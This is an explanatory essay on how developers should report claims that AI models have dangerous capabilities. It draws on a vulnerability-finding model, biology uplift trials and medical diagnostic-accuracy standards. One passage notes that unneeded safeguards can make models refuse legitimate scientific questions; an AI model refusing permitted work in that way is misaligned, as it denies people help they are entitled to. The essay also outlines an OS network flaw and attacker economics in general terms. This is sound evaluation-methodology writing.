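# Reporting standards for claims that AI systems have dangerous capabilities

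## Capability claims and the measures used to test them

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do something dangerous, or can do it at some rate, scale or cost. AI developers make such claims about hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. Few outsiders can repeat the tests behind these claims, because the developer often restricts the model and withholds details that would help an attacker. Readers therefore have to judge the claim by the figures the developer chooses to publish.

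On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

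Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and David Lie replied that same month in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay for *The Globe and Mail*. They approved of the restricted release but complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Outsiders did not know how often Mythos had flagged sound code. Schneier and Lie argued that a model that finds hundreds of flaws with few mistakes would change the field, but that one that also produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort its output. They called for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures.

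The complaint is mostly fair, but Anthropic had published some information about false alarms. In a technical post released on the day of the announcement, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that they had concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects when a program accesses memory it should not, and they had not yet seen a false positive in their work on FFmpeg, a video-processing library. They acknowledged that no such near-perfect check exists for logic errors, where a program runs without crashing but does something its designers meant to forbid. They also reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

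That agreement suggests that most of the 198 flaws were real. It does not give the rate that Schneier and Lie wanted, which is the share of the model's first output that was wrong, because the reports were filtered before the contractors saw them. A second Mythos agent removed reports that looked false or trivial, and Anthropic then sent on the most severe of what remained. People had not checked the thousands of flaws either. Carlini and colleagues projected the totals for critical and high-severity flaws on the condition that the reviewed results would hold for the rest.

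### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word "weakness" instead of flaw in its glossary and includes weaknesses in procedures and controls as well as code. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of vulnerabilities, defines the term more broadly still, as any set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Under the first definition, two honest reviewers may count different numbers of vulnerabilities because they have to judge whether an attacker "could" use each flaw.

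An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that turns a vulnerability into an attack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on an online forum, compares a vulnerability to a design flaw in a padlock and an exploit to a lockpick made for that flaw. Many vulnerabilities never yield an exploit, so counting vulnerabilities does not measure how many attacks are possible. For example, Mythos found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg that lets an attacker write a few bytes where they do not belong, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

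A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Attackers prize zero-days because no fix exists. Zero-days are also useful for testing models, because a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody had described when its developer trained it.

A candidate is a possible vulnerability that a model has reported but no one has checked. During triage, people reproduce, judge and rank the candidates, then report the real ones to the maintainers. A candidate that survives this check is a confirmed finding. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) object that public debate uses the word "bug" for all these stages and treats every count as equivalent. If there is a fuller account of how a developer tested a model, it is usually in the model report, the document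 on tests and risks that Anthropic calls a system card.

### Four cells and four measures

Testers score a detection tool against a reference standard, which is the method or person whose judgment they treat as correct. The standard may be a crash detector, a maintainer or a panel of experts. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used another AI system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to judge 6,442 sampled warnings. Any mistake in the standard carries over into every figure computed from it.

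Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units of code that make up software, and 100 of them contain a flaw. A tool flags 90 of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the 9,900 sound ones. Each function belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it is flawed and whether the tool flagged it.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 99 false positives | 189 |
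| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 9,801 true negatives | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really flawed: 90 of 189, or about 48%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of flawed items that the tool flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the tool flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Medical papers often give the complement, 99%, under the name specificity.
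- Prevalence is the share of all items that are flawed: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

When sound functions outnumber flawed ones by 99 to 1, more than half of the alerts will be wrong from a tool that catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In a set of 10,000 functions, the tool would correctly flag 90 of the 100 flawed ones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 sound ones. Readers who see only the two percentages may well expect nearly all of the alerts to be right.

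Now let the same tool loose on 10,000 functions of which only 10 are flawed. It catches 9 and wrongly flags about 100, and precision drops to 9 in 109, or about 8%. The tool has not changed at all. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the relation is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

At this lower prevalence, half of the alerts would be real only if the tool flagged at most about one in 1,100 sound functions.

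*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, while the predictive values shift with the prevalence of the disease. Sensitivity, or recall, may be less stable when the test is for software bugs. Carlini and colleagues point out that in heavily audited code people have already removed almost all the trivial bugs, and the ones left are hard to find. If so, recall is likely to fall along with prevalence as code gets cleaner, and both declines lower precision.

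*SBVUL*, a November 2026 study, tests a method in which a language model marks suspect statements in code. The researchers used 200 vulnerable functions and 200 patched ones, in which maintainers had fixed the flaw. With Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, the method flagged 94% of the vulnerable functions and 54% of the patched ones, for a precision of 63%. Precision was 57.5% when a flag counted as correct only if a marked statement pointed to the actual flaw. But half of the sample was vulnerable, a far higher share than in real code. The researchers calculate that if 3% of functions were vulnerable, precision by the stricter measure would be about 4%, meaning that about one in 25 flagged functions would be flagged for the right reason.

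The 4% figure is based on the assumption that the model would flag ordinary sound code as often as patched code. Patched functions are probably harder to judge because they closely resemble the flawed versions, so the true figure may be better. Recall in the same experiment depended heavily on the unit counted, at 94% for functions and 61% for the individual statements that made those functions vulnerable.

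The people who assemble a test set determine its prevalence of positive cases, and a careless choice can make a measure meaningless. The test set in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) contained only vulnerable functions. No false positive was possible, so precision was 100% by construction, as the researchers acknowledge. A press release that quoted the 100% without this detail would be accurate but would not show how well the system avoids false positives.

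The opposite error is to report recall alone. Schneier and Lie had mentioned research on models that catch nearly every real bug but also report plausible, nonexistent ones in corrected code. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own vulnerability-finding system, found a similar pattern in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026). Fort tested six small models on a FreeBSD function containing a flaw that Mythos had found, and on the patched version, running each model three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 attempts on the original code, but in 12 of 18 attempts on the patched code they reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. A test of one function on a few small models cannot show how often Mythos itself is wrong, but it does show that a model can have perfect recall on flawed code and still often report false positives on patched code.

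### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

The third measure in the list, the false positive rate, causes the most confusion because people use its name for two different fractions. In the example with 100 flawed functions, 99 of the 9,900 sound functions triggered false alarms, a false positive rate of 1%. But 99 of the 189 alerts were false, and many writers would call that a false positive rate of 52%. The second fraction is more clearly called the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of AI tools that look for the side effects of medicines, gives both formulas and warns that the two terms are not interchangeable.

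A single paper can use both meanings. In *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, Linn and Grunau (2006) write *fpr* in small letters for the share of healthy people whom a test flags, and *FPR* in capitals for the share of positive results that are wrong. In their textbook example, doctors apply one test for coronary disease to three groups of patients. In every group, the test detects 60% of the ill and flags about 9% of the healthy. The *FPR* is under 2% where 90% of the patients are ill, 13% where half are ill, and 74% where 5% are ill. A careful reader can follow the paper because Linn and Grunau define their terms, which company statements seldom do.

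Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos, found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and saw a "false positive rate of about 30%" across its products. This presumably means that three in ten reports were wrong, which would be a respectable result. Under the textbook definition, it would mean that the models flagged 30% of the sound code they examined. That would be close to 3,000 false alarms for every 10,000 functions, and the 75 bugs would have been very hard to pick out.

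OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates "on detections" fell by more than 50%. The wording suggests this is the share of alerts that are wrong, but the size of the drop doesn't show the rate itself, which could have fallen from 80% to below 40% or from 2% to below 1%.

"True positive rate" has the same problem. Statisticians use it to mean recall. Anthropic has since published its counts of reviewed findings on a dashboard, and the dashboard's glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), defines the term as the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real, which is precision. A reader who knows the statistical meaning could mistake a figure about false alarms for one about missed flaws.

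Security teams tend to use "false positive rate" to mean the share of reported flaws that aren't real, because the textbook rate requires a count of sound items. An open-ended search doesn't produce that count. When a model looks for flaws in a browser, it returns only reports of flaws, and nobody lists everything in the browser that was fine. Developers can still publish the numerator and denominator of the fraction they use, so that readers can tell what was measured whatever it is called.

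### The least a reader needs

When a model searches real software for flaws, checking its reports fills in only the top row of the table. The flaws it missed remain unknown, and so do recall and prevalence, unless someone runs a separate test on code whose flaws are known. Doctors face a similar problem because, as Linn and Grunau note, giving everyone the definitive test is often unfeasible or unethical.

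Even a complete table would leave out the resources used to get the result. Pesoli and colleagues argue that candidate counts and a few examples can demonstrate capability but not whether the method is worth the resources it uses, while a list of only confirmed flaws omits the failed searches and the maintainers' time. They want "both numerators and denominators" and propose sixteen fields for every campaign. The review of drug-safety tools calls for five figures: sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, prevalence and the expected number of false alerts. Medicine has had an agreed checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, STARD, since 2003.

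Which figures a reader needs, at a minimum, to judge a capability claim is an open question. The candidates are the number of findings that proved real, the share of known flaws that the system missed, the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human checking. A long list is easy to ignore, and some figures may be impossible to supply while the flaws remain secret.

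## When one proven case is enough and when a rate is needed

The number of these figures a reader needs depends on what the developer has claimed. One demonstration can prove that a model can break into a web browser, while no number of failures fully proves that a model cannot help someone make a virus. Most capability claims fall into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
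|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model can do it at all | It found a serious flaw in OpenBSD | One case that others can check, with an account of any human help |
| Rate: it does so a certain share of the time | It builds a working exploit in half of its runs | The number of successes and the number of runs |
| Volume: it has done so many times | It found thousands of serious flaws | A count of confirmed findings without duplicates, or a check of a random sample |
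| Uplift: it helps people do it | Novices with the model can produce a virus | A trial that compares people with and without the model |
| Absence: it cannot do it | It cannot take over a company's network | Many failed runs by testers who tried hard to make it succeed |

Readers can easily mistake a claim about a rate for one about volume. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced them 181 times. That is a claim about a rate, though an imprecise one without the exact number of attempts. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes the result as "181 usable attacks", which sounds like a volume. The figure counts successful attempts on one set of flaws, not separate ways into Firefox.

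### What the OpenBSD flaw proves

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD is a good example of an existence claim because outsiders can follow every step. Computers that exchange data over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, acknowledge the data they receive. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of data, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start.

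This omission is usually harmless, but Mythos found that an attacker could set the start about two billion positions away from any sensible value, which made OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow. The system then treated the same number as both below the gap and above the highest acknowledged position. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crashed.

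OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed the flaw. This one case shows that Mythos can find a subtle error that human reviewers had missed for 27 years, and the claim would hold even if every other report from the model were wrong.

The case does not show how often such finds occur. Mythos found the flaw in a search of about 1,000 runs, which cost under $20,000. Its success rate is not one in a thousand, because in these searches Carlini and colleagues told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, so most runs probably had little chance of finding this flaw. They also chose to publish this flaw because it was the most critical of several dozen findings. We cannot tell from this one case whether the same search of another operating system would find ten such flaws or none.

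### Whether false alarms matter to an attacker

One reply to Schneier and Lie's complaint about missing error rates is that attackers don't care about them. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs only one working flaw.
2. The attacker can cheaply recognize the one that works.
3. Failed attempts cost the attacker little.
4. The published case is typical of what the model would find for an attacker.
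5. Therefore the model is dangerous however many false alarms it raises.

Attackers can often recognize success with little effort. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who breaks into a system usually knows it at once, because they gain access or extract something secret. A crash detector confirms memory errors just as quickly, though not logic errors, and a crash still has to be developed into an attack. Success is mostly harder to recognize in biology, where a would-be attacker with 100 plans for making a virus, 99 of them wrong, has no quick way to pick out the good one.

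The consequences of a failed attempt depend on where the attacker is working. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts affect later ones. Anyone can download OpenBSD's source code and search it privately a thousand times, and each failure uses only computing time. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a company's defenders may notice the attempts and block the attacker. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, while five attempts give only about 5%. An attacker can narrow that difference by building a copy of the target and practising on it.

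The premise that the published case is typical is the weakest of the four, because developers publish their best cases. The OpenBSD flaw also lets an attacker crash machines but not take them over or steal data from them. However, an atypical flaw can still do great harm when the software is widely used. This one exposed every OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

The argument therefore holds for some attacks, such as a private search of public code for memory errors, but even there it only removes the need to report false alarms. An attacker's average cost per success is the cost of making and checking one attempt, divided by the success rate. When checking costs almost nothing, false alarms hardly matter, but an attacker whose model succeeds once in 1,000 runs still pays 100 times as much per success as one whose model succeeds once in ten. Readers still need to know how many attempts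 the developer made. False alarms do matter to defenders, because they have to fix every real flaw, and someone has to sort through the false reports to find the real ones.

### Why claims of help need a controlled trial

Testing a model alone cannot establish that it helps people, because that also depends on the people using it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti cites this result in a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, but writes that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise could not do.

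To measure how much a model helps people, researchers need to know what similar people would achieve without it, since some would succeed with only a search engine and some would fail however much help they had. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, talent and patience should be about equal in both groups, and a difference in results too large for chance is probably due to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "human uplift study" for research that measures how much a model improves people's performance compared with existing tools such as internet search.

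*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run for the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

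The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

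That result does not show that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

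The cell-growing task shows why the comparison group matters. Among people with models, 69% succeeded, but so did 55% of people without them, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without the comparison group, a press release could have made the alarming claim that AI had enabled two thirds of novices to grow human cells.

Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for the trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% without models and 27% with them.

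An uplift result also applies only to the models, people and tasks in the trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials for the DNA task. Many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

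Uplift can also be much larger on computer tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on written and programming tasks in biology. Larger trials are also possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used 527 teams of non-experts to compare an unreleased model against internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

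### What it takes to claim that a model cannot do something

Surgeons faced the problem of proving absence long before AI developers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) noted that surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, and reminded them of a formula often called the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

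If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a developer reports no success in 60 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

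Trials with people are usually far smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model report for a system called Beam, describes a trial with 20 novices. Ten used Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The developers acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, yet they concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The design cannot support that conclusion. Both groups had a model, so the trial could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure what either adds to an internet search. Even if all ten people with one model had failed outright, the true success rate could have been as high as 26%. (The exact formula gives this figure, because the rule of three is too rough for ten cases.)

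Developers also have less direct ways to argue that a capability is absent. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes two. A developer can show that a new model scores lower than one already considered safe, or that it cannot do a step that experts consider essential to an attack. Each avoids a full trial, but the first works only if the older model was tested well enough, and the second only if attackers can't avoid the step the experts picked.

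All these arguments depend on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and other help that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, points out that a capability claim without these details is only a claim about one testing setup. It cites work by Apollo Research, a model-testing group, on models that fail when given a bare question but often succeed with better tools and prompts.

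*More compute, more capability* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measured how the computing budget affects test results. One test simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens could therefore have recorded 3,000 failures, applied the rule of three and reported a success rate below 0.1% for a task that some of the models could do with a larger budget. That claim would be worthless even though the arithmetic was correct, because the rule accounts only for chance in the sample, not for a budget too small to finish the task.

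Weak elicitation undermines a claim that a capability exists much less than a claim that it is absent, because a model that succeeds with poor tools and a small budget has still shown the capability. For claims of absence, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many cases they studied. Both questions apply well to AI. McCaslin and colleagues also propose that developers state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability.

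### Whether to warn early on thin evidence

Developers may see signs of a danger long before they can measure it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the unpatched flaws made some of their claims difficult to verify, but argued that defenders needed a head start before models with similar abilities became widely available.

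Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, makes a related argument that companies should start building biology safeguards before a trial proves they are needed. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial's result may have nothing ready when it arrives.

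The case against early warnings is that developers choose what goes into them, as Schneier and Lie complained, and that the warnings can be wrong. The Active Site trial gives the second worry some support, because a warning based on the experts' forecasts would have overstated how much the models of the time helped novices. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results. Unneeded safeguards can also do harm by making models refuse legitimate scientific questions. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies in industries such as tobacco and pharmaceuticals have used selective evidence to mislead the public about safety. They want AI developers to publish enough for outsiders to avoid both too much caution and too little.

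Both sides have a point, and Righetti offers a way to reconcile them by separating when to start building safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Thin evidence is enough to start building because being wrong would do only modest harm. It may also be enough to delay an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. By the same reasoning, a few verified flaws justified giving defenders early access to Mythos. The claim of thousands of serious flaws needed more evidence, and Anthropic could have called it a projection in the announcement itself.

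## How medicine standardized the reporting of test accuracy

Anthropic's projection assumed that the reviewed reports were typical of the rest. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they try a new scan or blood test on some patients and expect it to work as well on others. They have measured how misleading this assumption can be, and their findings led to STARD, a checklist that many medical journals ask authors to follow.

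In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give a defined group of patients the test under evaluation, called the index test, and compare the results with those of a reference standard. The disease the index test should detect is called the target condition. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of 1,295 people who went to a primary care doctor with a painful leg that was swollen or red. The target condition was a blood clot in a deep vein, which can cause these symptoms. The index test was the D-dimer test, which measures a fragment that clots leave in the blood. The reference standard was an ultrasound scan, repeated a week later if the first one looked normal. Every patient had both tests, and the people doing the scans did not know the blood results.

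The scans showed clots in 289 patients, and the blood test was abnormal in 271 of them, a sensitivity of 94%. It was also abnormal in 621 of the 1,006 patients without a clot, so its specificity was only 38%. About 30% of the abnormal results were correct, compared with 96% of the normal ones. The test is therefore good for ruling out a clot but not for confirming one.

### How much a study's design changes its result

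*Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies to see whether those with weak designs reported higher accuracy for the same test. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For the D-dimer test, the odds are 271 to 18 among patients with a clot and 621 to 385 among the rest, so the ratio is 9.3.

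They then compared the odds ratios of studies with and without each weakness. A relative odds ratio of 3 means that studies with the weakness report an odds ratio three times as high as studies without it. If the D-dimer test's odds ratio tripled to 28 while its sensitivity stayed at 94%, its specificity would appear to be 65% instead of 38%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) compares these results with those of a 2006 study by Rutjes and colleagues, who used the same approach on 31 other meta-analyses (reviews that pool many studies). The table gives the relative odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

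| Weakness in the design | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of ill and healthy people | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Patients not taken consecutively | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Reference standard includes the index test | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
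| Cut-off chosen after seeing the results | Not studied | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |
| Assessors knew the other test's result | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Only some patients had the reference standard | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

Both studies found the largest distortion when researchers recruited ill and healthy people separately. The figure of 4.9 is very uncertain because Rutjes and colleagues had only five such studies. The distortion was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking. The two studies' findings on consecutive patients differ, perhaps because excluding difficult cases makes a test look better, while excluding obvious ones makes it look worse. Neither study was an experiment, so papers with a given weakness may also have differed in other ways.

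The best argument for a reporting standard is that poorly reported studies tended to report higher test accuracy. Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of accuracy, was 1.4 times as high in studies that did not describe their patients as in those that did, and 1.7 times as high in studies that gave no criteria for the test. Good studies were also rare. Only 15 of the 218 test evaluations Lijmer and colleagues examined met all eight of their criteria, and only one of the 487 studies Rutjes and colleagues examined had every feature they wanted.

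### The main biases

Spectrum bias arises when the patients in a study are easier to classify than those the test is meant for. In the extreme case, researchers compare very sick people with healthy volunteers. Severe disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy people seldom have conditions that mimic the disease, which raises specificity. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher (presumably a ratio of odds ratios) in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them. A test set of famous software flaws and very simple code without flaws would inflate an AI model's measured accuracy in the same way.

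Researchers who recruit ill and healthy people separately set the prevalence themselves, but they can sometimes still recover the true precision, as Biesheuvel and colleagues show. They repeatedly drew samples containing all 289 patients with clots and a random 289 of the patients without. On average, 449 patients in a sample had abnormal blood tests, of whom 271 had clots and 178 did not, so precision appeared to be 60%, twice the true figure. But they knew they had sampled 28.7% of the patients without clots, so they could multiply the 178 by 3.48 to account for the rest, which brought precision back to 30%. Researchers who take their healthy group from a population of unknown size cannot make this correction.

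Partial verification means that only some patients get the reference standard, often for good reason. An angiogram, the definitive test for narrowed heart arteries, involves threading a tube into the body, so doctors order it mostly for patients whose heart scan looked abnormal.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a scan flags 210 of them along with 210 of the 700 healthy patients. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 70%. Doctors then send all 420 flagged patients for an angiogram, but only one in ten of the other 580. They will find about 9 of the 90 ill patients the scan missed and 49 of the 490 healthy patients it cleared. Among the patients who had an angiogram, the scan's sensitivity appears to be 96% (210 of 219) and its specificity 19% (49 of 259).

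Pavlou and colleagues report a real study of heart scans with much the same pattern. The scans had a raw sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 13%, which became 65% and 67% after a statistical correction for patients who had no angiogram. The correction relies on those patients being similar to patients who had the same scan result and did have an angiogram. This may be false if doctors also used unrecorded symptoms to decide who should have one.

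In the invented example, the odds ratio is 5.4 whether doctors verify all patients or only some, because the errors in sensitivity and specificity cancel out. So a relative odds ratio close to 1, like those in the last row of the table, does not show that partial verification is harmless.

Sometimes every patient gets a reference standard, but not the same one. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers treated a year without signs of a clot as evidence that there had been none. The scans were right for 91% of the patients who had angiograms and 96% of all 131. The researchers thought the true figure was between the two, probably nearer to 96%.

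Incorporation bias occurs when the reference standard includes the result of the index test. One study evaluated X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. Its reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same images. The study therefore partly compared the images with themselves, which exaggerates accuracy. The researchers acknowledged the problem but had no independent standard to use.

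A test's reported accuracy can also mislead if researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the results. Many tests produce a number, and the cut-off is where "abnormal" begins. The D-dimer study used 500 nanograms per milliliter, in line with existing guidelines. If the researchers had tried many cut-offs on their own patients and reported the best, their choice would have partly reflected chance and would probably have done worse on new patients. This risk is greatest in small studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a stain for detecting a mutation in bowel tumors, lists cut-offs set afterwards or never fully defined among its main concerns. AI developers run a similar risk if they decide what counts as a success only after seeing a model's results.

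### From 25 items to 30

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) recounts how researchers, journal editors and others drew up the first version of the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD) as a minimum list of items that every study report should include. They chose items that would help readers judge the risk of bias and whether the findings applied to their own patients. Two dozen journals published the list in 2003.

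*Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the STARD group revised its checklist. More than 200 journals had adopted the original 25 items, but reporting had improved only modestly. In 2013 the steering committee decided to add newer evidence about bias and make the list easier to use. A small team reviewed 113 articles and reports, then surveyed 85 people, including statisticians, doctors, editors and a science journalist, twice about the 25 original items and eight possible new ones. The second survey covered items on which fewer than 75% had agreed in the first, and the steering committee settled what remained at a two-day meeting in Amsterdam in September 2014. Another 32 people then tried out the draft, including four trainee radiologists who checked a published paper against it.

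The final list has 30 items. Several additions make it harder for authors to present a weak result as a strong one. Authors now state their hypothesis, because without one they can more easily interpret whatever they find generously. They also say where they registered the study and where the full protocol is available, so readers can check whether they reported only the convenient results. They also name their funders. The final list does not include a proposed item on data sharing.

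The group chose to keep one general list for all medical tests because it believed authors and editors would accept that more readily than a separate list for each kind. Some of the laboratory experts who tried the draft objected that it might not cover matters important to their field, such as how staff collect and store samples. The group responded by encouraging extensions for particular fields.

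### What authors have to report

The items on participants let readers judge whether the patients resemble those who will get the test in practice. Authors state who was eligible, how, where and when they identified these patients, and whether they took a consecutive series, a random sample or whoever was convenient. A consecutive series includes everyone who qualifies during a set period, which stops researchers from picking the easy cases. In one such series, ultrasound performed by emergency doctors to look for leg clots had a sensitivity of 70%. Pavlou and colleagues contrast this with studies of nonconsecutive patients that reported 100%, possibly because they left out difficult cases. Authors also describe how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other conditions the patients without it had.

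Authors describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it over any alternatives, and say whether the people applying it knew the index test's result. A flawed reference standard can make an accurate test look inaccurate. An early study of chest CT scans for COVID-19 found a specificity of only 25%, but its reference standard was a single laboratory test that misses some early infections, so some of the apparent false positives may have been real infections.

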